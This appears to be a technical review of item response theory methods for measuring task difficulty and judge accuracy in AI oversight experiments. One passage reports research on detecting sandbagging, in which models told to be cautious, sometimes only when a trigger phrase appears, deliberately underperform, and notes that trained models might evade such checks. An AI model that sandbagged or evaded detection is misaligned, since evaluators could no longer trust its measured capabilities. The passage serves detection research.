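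Models with more parameters also need more data. Harris reports that a standard program of the 1980s required about 1,000 test-takers for the three-parameter model, while one for the Rasch model required about 200. Even 3,000 can be too few. Harris estimated the difficulties of 14 items from the simulated answers of 3,000 test-takers, so the true difficulties were known. Thirteen estimates were within 0.3 of the true values, but the easiest item, with a true difficulty of −1.34, was estimated at −3.90. Probably so few simulated test-takers failed it that the data barely showed where its curve began to fall.

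The data also don't determine the zero point, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The analyst has to choose it, for instance by setting the average ability to 0. If discriminations vary, the data don't determine the unit either, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts usually fix the unit by setting the standard deviation of ability to 1. With the average set to 0, an ability of 0 means average *for this group*, so the same surgery question will get a higher difficulty when the model is fitted to students than when it is fitted to surgeons.

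### Linking tests that different groups took

Suppose novices take test X and experts take test Y, and we fit a separate model to each test, setting that group's average ability to 0. A difficulty of 2 then means 2 units above the average novice's ability on X, but 2 units above the average expert's on Y. If the tests share no items, we can't tell from the data whether a group is able and took a hard test or is weak and took an easy one.

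The experimenter can solve this by giving both groups some of the same questions, called *anchor items*. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook from the American National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), lists this among its standard designs for linking tests. Suppose the anchor items have an average difficulty of 1.0 in the novices' fit and −0.5 in the experts' fit. Because the items are the same, the gap of 1.5 must come from the different zero points. Adding 1.5 to every number in the experts' fit puts both tests on the novices' scale. The average expert then has an ability of 1.5, and an item with a difficulty of 2 in the experts' fit has a difficulty of 3.5.

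An average novice would have a 3% chance of knowing the answer to that item, although no novice ever saw it. Linking matters for oversight experiments because it can place questions on a judge's scale even when they are far too hard for the judge to answer.

*IRT Equating using mirt*, a tutorial, describes three ways to do the calculation. The first is to fit the tests separately and then shift one scale, as above, also stretching it if discriminations vary. The second is to fit one test and hold the anchors at the resulting values while fitting the other. The third is to fit everything at once and treat the questions a group never saw as missing data. Researchers disagree about which method works best in which situation, so Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever* compared 69 techniques for matching scores across tests, using data from 1,000 real exams.

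Anchors also cannot link tests that measure different things. According to the National Academies' *Uncommon Measures* (1999), calibrating items this way works only when they all assess the same material and a large, representative group has answered them. Items that are hard for people may not be hard for models, so anchors that link two groups of people may not link people to models.

### How much one answer tells

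An answer is most useful when it could have gone either way. If a surgeon correctly names the bone in the upper arm, nobody learns much about the surgeon. The same goes for a novice who fails a question that nearly all novices fail. *Item information* puts a number on this. For an item that cannot be guessed it is

I = *a*² P(1 − P)

which is largest where P is one half. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

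Guessing makes each answer worth less. If *s* is the chance of knowing the answer, the formula becomes I = *a*² *s*² (1 − P)/P. With *a* = 1 this gives:

| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended item | 0.045 | 0.105 | 0.197 | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| Two-choice item | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.049 | 0.022 |

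Suppose an experimenter wants a standard error of 0.3 logits, which requires total information of about 11. If the questions' difficulty matches the judge's ability, that takes about 44 open-ended questions or 133 two-choice ones. If the questions are two logits above the judge's ability, it takes about 106 open-ended questions or nearly 1,000 two-choice ones. It takes so many two-choice questions because the judge gets 56% of them right, close to the 50% that a judge who knows nothing would get by guessing. An experimenter who wants to study judges on questions too hard for them should measure their ability on easier questions, and use stronger test-takers and anchor items to find the difficulty of the hard ones.

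Items that are too easy also reveal little about how test-takers differ. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) compares three models that score 87.6%, 91% and 91.5% on a well-known mathematics test. On one of the paper's own tasks, writing short formal proofs, the same models score 35%, 94% and 49%. Part of that spread may be because writing formal proofs is a different skill from getting the right final answer. But a test on which everyone scores around 90% has little room to show differences of any kind. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that a test becomes useless when most models pass nearly all of it, but that there is no harm if only the best two or three do.

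Information also makes *adaptive testing* possible. A program picks the item with the most information at its current estimate of the test-taker's ability, records the answer, updates the estimate and picks again.

### Is one ability enough?

All the formulas so far assume that the answers reflect a single ability. An analyst can check this by testing whether a model with two or three abilities predicts the data much better, or by using factor analysis to find groups of scores that rise and fall together.

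Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did both in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, with up to 192 language models and 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, they counted a response as correct if it refused a harmful request, answered a harmless request that looks harmful, or was truthful. They estimated a separate ability for each benchmark and, for the 134 models with complete data, looked at how the eight abilities were related.

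A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The third is less certain, because one of their methods for counting factors gives only two, and so does one of their criteria when they fit the individual prompts directly. They treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion.

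A single ability score can hide opposing strengths and weaknesses. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless ones. Models that did well on either refusal benchmark tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77), so averaging the three scores partly cancels out the differences between models. A single "judging ability" score could have a similar problem. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, open debate made judges better at spotting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones, and a single score would hide this. An experimenter can guard against this by fitting the model separately to right and wrong answers and checking whether the same judges do well on both.

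### Independent answers and fair items

IRT also assumes that, once ability and difficulty are accounted for, a test-taker's answer to one item doesn't help predict their answer to another. Ten questions about the same story would violate this assumption, because someone who misreads the story may miss several of them. The ten answers then carry less information than ten independent answers would, so error bars calculated under the assumption are too narrow. To detect the problem, an analyst subtracts the predicted probability from each answer and checks whether the remainders for any two items are correlated.

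Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems systematically violate the assumption. A model's answers depend on how a question is phrased, on the instructions before it, and on settings such as how much randomness the developer allows. The same people usually write all of a benchmark's questions in a similar style, so a model that does poorly on questions in that style will lose points throughout. Jo and Wilson recommend writing several phrasings of each question and treating the answers as one cluster instead of as separate evidence. This helps only to the extent that the phrasings cover the ways people would really ask the question.

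The remaining assumption is that an item is equally difficult for everyone of equal ability. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a model that saw a test question during training, which makes the item easy for that model and hard for others that are just as capable. One check, devised by Erling Andersen, is to split the test-takers into high and low scorers and fit the Rasch model to each half. If the item difficulties differ between the halves by more than chance would explain, the Rasch model does not fit. Experimenters should check anchor items above all, because a faulty anchor shifts every number on the linked test. In the novice and expert example, every anchor should move by about 1.5 logits between the two fits, and experimenters should drop one that moves by 3.

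Researchers have long disagreed about what to do with items that don't fit the model. Strict followers of Rasch discard them because they think the items measure something else. Others add parameters until the model describes the data. In an oversight experiment, discarding items that fit badly may remove the deceptive questions that a protocol has to cope with. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the two-parameter model after finding that discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. Adding a guessing floor improved the fit, by one common measure, on only one of the eight benchmarks. But the language models they tested wrote free-text replies, so this result is no reason to leave the floor out when judges choose between two options.

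### Shorter tests and suspicious patterns

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ordinary fits were unstable with so few test-takers. When they split the models into halves, the 25 HarmBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other. Adding priors raised this to 76%.

They then tested whether a few well-chosen items could replace the whole suite, selecting the items using three quarters of the models and testing them on the rest. Three 25-item tests, one for each factor, ranked the held-out models much as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. Random sets of the same size had correlations of 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection helped a lot for truthfulness and little for contextual harm. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error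 than ten random ones. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

A fitted item response model can also flag a test-taker whose pattern of answers is unlikely, such as one who fails easy items but passes hard ones. This might reveal *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item, only to one category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models, the check caught 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of the triggered runs, but only 35% of those where the model was cautious throughout. A model that changes all its answers in the same direction looks like an ordinary model with a different ability.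 Comparing its ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs, but that requires an estimate from when the model wasn't sandbagging.

The evidence about sandbagging is indirect. The instructions made models refuse more, which raised their scores on this benchmark by a median of 1.69 logits when the caution applied to every item. A model hiding its skill at mathematics might produce a different pattern, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect that a model trained to evade detection would be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

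In a post about the paper, they warn that future models will need their own calibration and validation. Their test could not rule this out, because they chose the held-out models at random from the same generations as the rest. Truong and Koyejo describe a tougher test that fits the scale to models released before a certain date and predicts the answers of models released afterwards. For oversight, predicting later models' answers matters more than the savings from shorter tests, because the purpose is to learn about models stronger than any in the data.

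### The theory behind the scale

Jo and Wilson object that IRT assumes a particular theory of capability, in which ability is a hidden quantity that produces the answers. Two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates. In their tests of seven open models, one model was equally accurate at judging whether any word in a list belongs to a given category and at recognising sarcasm, but IRT gave it a lower ability estimate for sarcasm because those questions were easier. Someone with a different theory might reject that conclusion. For example, if capability consists of separate skills that a model either has or lacks, the useful result is a list of those skills rather than a single position on a line.

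They reply that a plain average also assumes a theory, usually unstated, in which every question is equally informative about capability, so reporting percentages doesn't avoid the choice. They ask evaluators to state what a higher score is supposed to mean and, where possible, to repeat the analysis under a different theory and check whether the conclusions hold.

The plain average is a weaker choice than IRT for predicting how judges will do on harder questions, because it gives the same forecast for every question. An experimenter can test IRT's forecasts by hiding some of the answers, fitting the scale to the rest and counting how often it predicts the hidden ones correctly. Truong and Koyejo report that a relative of the Rasch model with several abilities predicts hidden answers well. Given one right and one wrong answer from the hidden set, it typically assigns the right one a higher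 probability of being correct 92% to 97% of the time. But they hid answers at random, so the model had already seen other answers to the same questions and from the same test-takers. Hiding all the answers to the hardest questions would be closer to the kind of prediction an oversight experiment requires.

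## How can a task's difficulty be measured, and difficult for whom?

When a task's difficulty is estimated from test-takers' answers, the estimate is relative to those test-takers. In an oversight experiment, the overseen model solves the task and the judge checks its answer. When the judge is a model, the experimenter usually hopes the result will apply to people too. A "harder task" may therefore be harder for people, the judge model or the overseen model to solve, or its answers may be harder to check.

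These often put items in different orders, so one scale is not enough, and people and models differ in more than ability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, and notes that AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. The order can also differ between a judge model and an overseen model. For example, a question about a story is easy for a model that has read the story and nearly impossible for one that hasn't, however capable it is. In an experiment on rating summaries, described below, model judges had more trouble than human judges with factual accuracy and less with organisation.

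Checking an answer can be easier or harder than solving the task. The factors of 2,047 are easier to check than to find. But the difficulty of checking depends on the answer as well as the question, so a forty-page proof that two even numbers have an even sum would take longer to check than anyone who knows some algebra would need to prove the same fact.

### How many people succeed, and how long they take

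The share of people who solve an item is the most direct measure of its difficulty for people, but estimating it accurately takes many attempts. If 20 people try an item that half the population can solve, the measured rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. If only 5% can solve it, all 20 will fail more than a third of the time. The success rate also can't distinguish a ten-minute task from a ten-hour one if every expert eventually solves both.

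METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses time instead. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them generally the same instructions as the AI systems, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For each AI system it then fits

log-odds of success = α − β log₂ *t*

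where *t* is the human time in minutes, α rises with the system's ability, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles the Rasch model with human time supplying the difficulty, except that METR fits a separate slope β for each system, while the Rasch model uses one slope for all test-takers. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, so log₂ *t* = α/β. With α = 4 and β = 0.5, the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, and the system would succeed on 18% of tasks eight times as long.

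By May 2026, models were becoming too capable for METR's existing tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had explained that long horizons are hard to measure because people have to spend a long time on each task, and realistic hard tasks often need grading by hand. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

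The update also includes open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments is close to what a judge does in a debate, so a model with a long time horizon on checkable tasks may still judge debates poorly.

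The human times are rough. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people typically attempted each of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set, and that 29% of the times are expert estimates because METR had no valid measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which is reassuring for anyone tracking the trend but less so for an experimenter who needs to know how hard particular tasks are. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they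 are.

The time a task takes people also leaves much of its difficulty for AI unexplained. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time fully explained difficulty, most of these tasks would have given mixed results.

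Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, nevertheless found a strong overall relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. They estimated tasks' difficulties by fitting a two-parameter item response model to AI systems' results, then compared them with METR's human times. The logarithm of human time rose linearly with difficulty, which accounted for 81% of its variation, and each unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to be curved and found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. The two results are compatible because METR's tasks range from single computer actions to many hours of research engineering, and a relationship can be strong over that whole range but very weak within part of it. An experimenter who used 3-minute tasks as the easy items and 30-minute tasks as the hard ones would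 hardly have changed the difficulty for AI.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the line should stay straight for tasks longer than those already tested. They cite two studies, one on video understanding and one on a broad range of economically relevant work, in which human time predicted AI success poorly. A further problem for oversight is that METR times people *doing* a task. A program that took 15 hours to write might take one hour or thirty to review. To measure the difficulty of checking by time, an experimenter would have to time reviewers.

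### Difficulty fitted to models' answers

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty without human input. For each of six question sets, they collected the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models from a public leaderboard, fitted the Rasch model, and sorted the questions into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest. When they tested newer models that were not used in the fit, accuracy fell consistently as the bins got harder, so the scale carried over to these models.

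This measure agreed poorly with human-based measures of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues compared it with school grade levels, expert ratings, and stand-ins such as answer length or the number of reasoning steps. The highest rank correlation was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but at −0.08 in MATH. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU questions that Bowman and colleagues used, longer answers went with easier questions (−0.28).

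These comparisons don't show that people and models struggle with different questions, because none of the measures records how people did on them. Several measures also have only a few levels, and each question set covers a limited range of difficulty, which lowers correlations. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had measured times and a far wider range of difficulty. Human and model difficulty rankings probably agree when tasks differ greatly in difficulty but often differ for tasks of a similar level. An experiment that compares neighbouring levels therefore needs difficulty measured on the kind of test-taker it studies, whether people or models.

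Kordi and colleagues also tested whether training at one difficulty helps at another (*cross-difficulty generalization*). A developer who can label only easy items might train a judge on those and hope it works on hard ones. The researchers trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the questions and answers in one bin at a time, and tested them on the other nine. The gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance, until some models did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins, but its performance dropped quickly on the harder half. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered the same model's scores on easy questions.

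Hase and colleagues had earlier found that training on easy data worked almost as well for hard questions as training on hard data. Kordi and colleagues attribute their different result to their finer bins and to Hase and colleagues' use of human difficulty labels. However, their bins were small, with about 130 questions each for GSM8K, and they trained models to solve problems, not to judge solutions. They cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which models trained to grade answers could generalise from easy items to hard ones even when models trained to solve them did not. That study is more relevant to oversight, but it also used human difficulty labels.

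### Predicting difficulty before anyone has tried the item

All of these methods require somebody to attempt the item. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts difficulty from the question's text, a method called *amortized calibration*. A language model converted each question and a short description of its dataset into 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula converted those into a difficulty. Across 22 datasets and 172 models, the predicted difficulties fitted the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated the ordinary way, including answers kept out of the fit.

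In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) extended this to coding tasks that take an AI agent many steps. They predicted difficulty from the task description, the existing code, the tests and a correct solution. The table gives the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure (guessing would give 0.5). The baseline uses only average success rates, with no information about the individual task. The last column is a ceiling because it uses difficulties fitted to the actual results, including those being predicted.

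| Held out | Baseline | Predicted difficulty | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Some tasks from SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Some tasks from GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Some tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| All of SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.674 | 0.913 |
| All of GSO | 0.637 | 0.719 | 0.912 |

On new tasks from a familiar benchmark, prediction closed between 30% and 54% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Part of that success depended on seeing the tests and the solution. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.786 with the task description alone and 0.845 with all the information included. Experimenters can use the ground truth this way when they have it, but nobody has it for the unsolved tasks on which oversight will eventually have to work.

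AUC also overstates how well these predictors judge difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, gave all 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks the same difficulty and still got an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task. Readers can correct for this in Ge and colleagues' results by looking at the improvement over the baseline instead of the raw AUC. Krsteski and Meyer used the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty within each benchmark. Their best predictor reached 0.399 on new tasks and 0.225 on benchmarks it had never seen. If both sets of difficulties roughly follow bell curves, the predictor puts about 64% and 58% of pairs of tasks in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. That is good enough for choosing which candidate items to try first, but much too imprecise for placing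 an item on a difficulty scale.

### The difficulty of checking

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how checking solutions relates to solving problems. Fifteen models attempted 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, 64 times each. The study measured each problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all the models. The models then graded samples of one another's solutions without seeing the answer key. Where possible, the samples contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

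Difficulty mainly affected how often graders accepted correct solutions. Acceptance of these rose steadily from the hardest quarter of the problems to the easiest, while the rate at which graders caught wrong solutions showed no clear trend. Graders often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were grading. In 39% of the wrongful rejections on the hard problems, the grader's own solution contained a mistake. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges graded far better when they had a correct solution to compare with.

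Success at catching *wrong* solutions depended on the strength of the model that had produced them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so strong models' tendency to fail on harder problems can't fully explain the gap. Weak models contradicted themselves or made other visible slips, while strong models more often made one early mistake and reasoned consistently from it.

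Using a stronger grader helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where accuracy (averaged over right and wrong solutions) rose in step with the grader's own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and on hard problems in the other two subjects, stronger graders did no better than weaker ones. On hard verbal reasoning problems, graders did worse than chance.

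An experimenter who calibrates items by how often models solve them will therefore learn something about when judges wrongly reject correct answers, but very little about when they miss errors, which is the main danger in oversight. To measure how hard an error is to catch, the experimenter needs judges' verdicts on that particular wrong answer, and those verdicts may not apply when a stronger model gives a more convincing wrong answer to the same question. All the graders here were models working without debate or other help, so people using an oversight protocol might show a different pattern.

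There is some evidence that human and model judges find different cases hard. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared eight people with 17 language models. Each rated 1,600 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted an extended Rasch model with terms for the summary's quality, the rater's strictness and the severity of each criterion, then measured how far the actual ratings lay from the Rasch model's predictions. Large deviations, which they call *residual hardness*, mark cases that raters found hard to judge consistently.

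Human and model raters agreed moderately about quality (a rank correlation of 0.37) but very little about which cases were hard (0.09). When Cong and colleagues kept only the three expert raters and the seven larger models, agreement on quality rose to 0.69, but agreement on hardness stayed at 0.09. With so few human raters, each hardness figure is noisy, and noise alone would push the correlation towards zero. The differences between criteria are more reliable because they average over all the summaries. Consistency was hard to rate in 75% of cases for the models and 51% for people, while coherence was hard to rate in 35% of cases for the models and 57% for people. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. The data also contain no ground truth, so "hard" here means that the ratings were unstable, not necessarily that they were wrong.

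### Items that nobody solves

The hardest items in a test are the most useful for extrapolation, but their difficulty is the least certain. An item that every test-taker fails has no finite difficulty estimate, just as a test-taker with a perfect score has no finite ability estimate. A prior makes the estimate finite but also largely determines it. Suppose 20 models, all with an ability of 0, fail an item. If the analyst assumes that difficulties are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable difficulty is 2.1 logits. With a standard deviation of 3, the same data give 3.8 logits.

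Many analysts drop items on which every model gets the same result. Liu and colleagues left out every task in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, that no model had solved, because the estimates would be unreliable. Truong and colleagues removed questions with identical responses. Either choice is reasonable for estimating abilities, but in an oversight experiment it removes the hardest tasks, and which tasks are removed depends on which models were available.

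Failures give a lower bound on difficulty. If 20 equally able test-takers all fail an item, and nobody can guess the answer, then with 95% confidence their chance of success is below 14%, which puts the item at least 1.8 logits above their ability. With 200 failures, the bound rises to 4.2 logits. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and repeated runs of one model are not. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI system's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent, so 200 failures by one model are much weaker evidence of difficulty than one failure each by 200 models.

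The bound also assumes that a right answer exists and that the experimenter knows it. An item with a wrong answer key looks very hard, because the scoring counts every correct answer as a failure. One possible sign of this error in a multiple-choice test is that success falls with ability, because weak test-takers sometimes guess the option marked as right while strong ones almost never choose it. If the strongest test-takers all choose the same rejected answer, the experimenter should check the key. Their agreement doesn't prove the key wrong, since strong models can share a misconception, and an item that exploits one may be just what an oversight experiment needs.

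Faulty answer keys can also make oversight of strong models look worse than it is. Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on 2% of questions. If a model errs on 30% of questions, about one in twenty of its apparent errors are correct answers, but if it errs on only 2%, about half are. A judge who accepts those answers is right, but the experiment counts each one as a missed error. This could explain some of the drop from 68% to 17% in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, though it could explain most of the drop only if the key was often wrong on the problems they compared.

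Outside information can narrow the range. A verified solution from a more capable model or a human expert shows that the item is at least solvable. Results from several such test-takers, linked to the others through anchor items, can give it a finite difficulty. Human completion time can also help. Nguyen and Fithian estimate each task's difficulty by combining the AI systems' results with the typical difficulty of tasks that take people equally long, so even a task that every system fails gets a finite value. That value is reliable only if the relationship between time and difficulty holds for tasks of that length.

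Predictions from a task's text are too weak to settle its difficulty, but they can show which failures to investigate. Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking at tasks that turn out much harder than predicted, because some will be impossible to complete as set up or will have a faulty grader. Many others will simply be hard, since the predictions are so imprecise. Until someone has produced and verified a solution, an experimenter can report only a lower bound on the task's difficulty, and even that bound may be wrong if the answer key is.

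## How should a judge's accuracy with help be modelled across difficulty?

Once judges and questions are on one scale, an analyst can add the oversight protocol to the formula as another term. For an unaided judge with ability θ, accuracy on a two-choice question of difficulty *b* was 0.5 + 0.5 σ(θ − *b*). The simplest way to add a protocol is to suppose that it raises the judge's ability by a fixed number of logits, δ:

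P = 0.5 + 0.5 σ(θ + δ − *b*)

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) contains the closest published model. In its data, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, three alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The model estimates each person's ability separately for working alone and working with AI. It also allows each question's difficulty to change when people have help, and one version adds a term for each chatbot. But the participants were solving problems with a cooperative chatbot, whereas a judge must decide whether to trust a model's answer. The equations also don't include a minimum accuracy for guessing.

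The floor matters because guessing can hide an effect. Suppose a protocol adds 1.5 logits to the judge's probability of knowing the answer at every difficulty, and an analyst converts two-choice accuracies into logits without allowing for guesses. The effect will appear to be 1.4 logits on questions two logits below the judge's ability, 1.2 on questions at the judge's ability, 0.6 on questions two logits above it and 0.1 on questions four logits above it. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the protocol stops working on hard questions.

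### Two protocols that help in different places

A protocol need not act like extra ability. Take a judge with an ability of 0 and two invented protocols. Protocol A raises the judge's ability by 1.5 logits, as a debate might if it helped the judge follow arguments slightly beyond their usual reach. Protocol B settles a fifth of the questions outright, however hard they are, and does nothing for the rest. A critic who occasionally finds a decisive fact that anyone can check, like the factors of 2,047, might have this effect. With π for the share of questions settled, accuracy under B is

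P = 0.5 + 0.5 [π + (1 − π) σ(θ − *b*)]

This term isn't in Riedl and Weidmann's model either.

| Difficulty | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 94% | 75% | 56% | 51% |
| Points gained with A | 4 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Points gained with B | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

On the two easier groups, A gains an average of 10 points and B gains 3. Across all four groups, A gains an average of 9 points and B gains 6. Either average would lead an experimenter to recommend A, even though B is better on every question more than about 2.6 logits above the judge's ability. As questions get harder still, A's gain shrinks towards zero and B's approaches 10 points.

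A's effect is constant in logits but not in percentage points. Adding 1.5 logits multiplies the odds of knowing the answer by about 4.5. This raises the chance of knowing from 50% to 82% at a difficulty of 0, but only from 2% to 8% at a difficulty of 4. Accuracy rises by half as much in each case, since the judge would have guessed right half the time anyway. Accuracy also rises little on very easy questions, because the judge already knows most of the answers. It rises most, by 18 points, on questions 0.75 logits above the judge's ability.

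B, by contrast, always settles the same share of questions, but its effect on the odds of knowing grows from 0.2 logits on the easiest group to 0.4, 1.1 and 2.7 on the hardest. Someone who tested B only on the two easiest groups and assumed a constant effect in logits would predict a gain of less than half a point at a difficulty of 4, where the true gain is 10 points.

Two kinds of number avoid this trouble. One is the uplift at a stated distance between difficulty and ability, such as "13 points on questions two logits above the judge". The other is the difficulty at which accuracy falls to a chosen threshold:

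| | Unaided | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls to 75% at a difficulty of | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy falls to 60% at a difficulty of | 1.4 | 2.9 | never |

The winner depends on the threshold, so the experimenter should choose the threshold before seeing the data. The answer "never" assumes that B still settles a fifth of the questions that are harder than any tested.

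### Letting the effect vary

When an analyst doesn't know in advance which pattern a protocol follows, the effect can have terms of its own:

δ = δ₀ + δ₁*b* + δ₂*m*

Here *m* is the ability of the overseen model, δ₁ is the change in the effect per logit of difficulty, and δ₂ is the change per logit of the model's ability. δ₁ is zero for protocol A and positive for protocol B. B's effect curves upwards, so a straight line fits it only roughly.

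Researchers in medicine and education already fit models in which a treatment's effect varies from item to item. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) applies such a model to 24 antidepressant trials, with 5,313 patients and a 17-symptom scale. The drugs helped on average, but the effect's standard deviation across symptoms was nearly as large as its mean. In simulations, ignoring such variation made standard errors up to 50% too small.

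They could also find interactions that did not exist. In an oversight experiment, weak judges' scores depend mostly on the easier questions and strong judges' scores on the harder ones. A protocol that works better on easy questions can therefore seem to work better for weak judges, even when weak and strong judges would gain equally on the same question. Researchers can distinguish the two cases with a model that gives each question its own effect and estimates how those effects are related to difficulty.

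Effects can vary between people too. In simulations in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025), a hierarchical IRT model that assumed the same treatment effect for everybody estimated the average effect correctly when that assumption was true, but was substantially biased when the effect varied mildly between people. Riedl and Weidmann allow for such variation by modelling ability alone and ability with AI separately, and their data suggest that it is large. The two abilities correlated at 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three. Experimenters therefore can't assume that the best judges without help will also be the best with it.

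The term for the overseen model is harder to estimate. Riedl and Weidmann had each chatbot attempt every question 50 times, which showed how likely it was to be right. Questions that were harder for people tended to be harder for the chatbots too (the correlation between human difficulty and chatbot success was −0.40 for GPT-4o and −0.58 for Llama). The analysis therefore needs separate terms for the judge and the model, because a protocol's effect may shrink with difficulty either because the questions are harder for the judge or because the model helping them is wrong more often.

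With both included, a logit of solo ability added only 0.46 logits when people had help. People who were good at working with AI, over and above their solo ability, gained slightly more on questions the chatbot usually got right. These interactions improved the model's predictions very little, by 5.8 units with a standard error of 4.8. Two chatbots are also too few to show how help changes with a chatbot's strength. Working alone, GPT-4o was 32 points more accurate than Llama, but people working with GPT-4o were only about six points more accurate than people working with Llama.

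In oversight, δ₂ could be positive or negative, because a stronger model may argue better for wrong answers as well as right ones. The analyst therefore has to estimate δ₂ separately for right and wrong answers.

### Telling right from wrong, or just agreeing

Judges with the same overall accuracy can catch very different shares of a model's wrong answers. Suppose a judge follows the answer-or-defer strategy with a model that is right on 60% of the questions the judge doesn't know. At every difficulty, this judge is exactly as accurate as one using Protocol B. But on the hardest group of questions, the judge using B would catch about 61% of the model's wrong answers, while the deferring judge would catch 2%.

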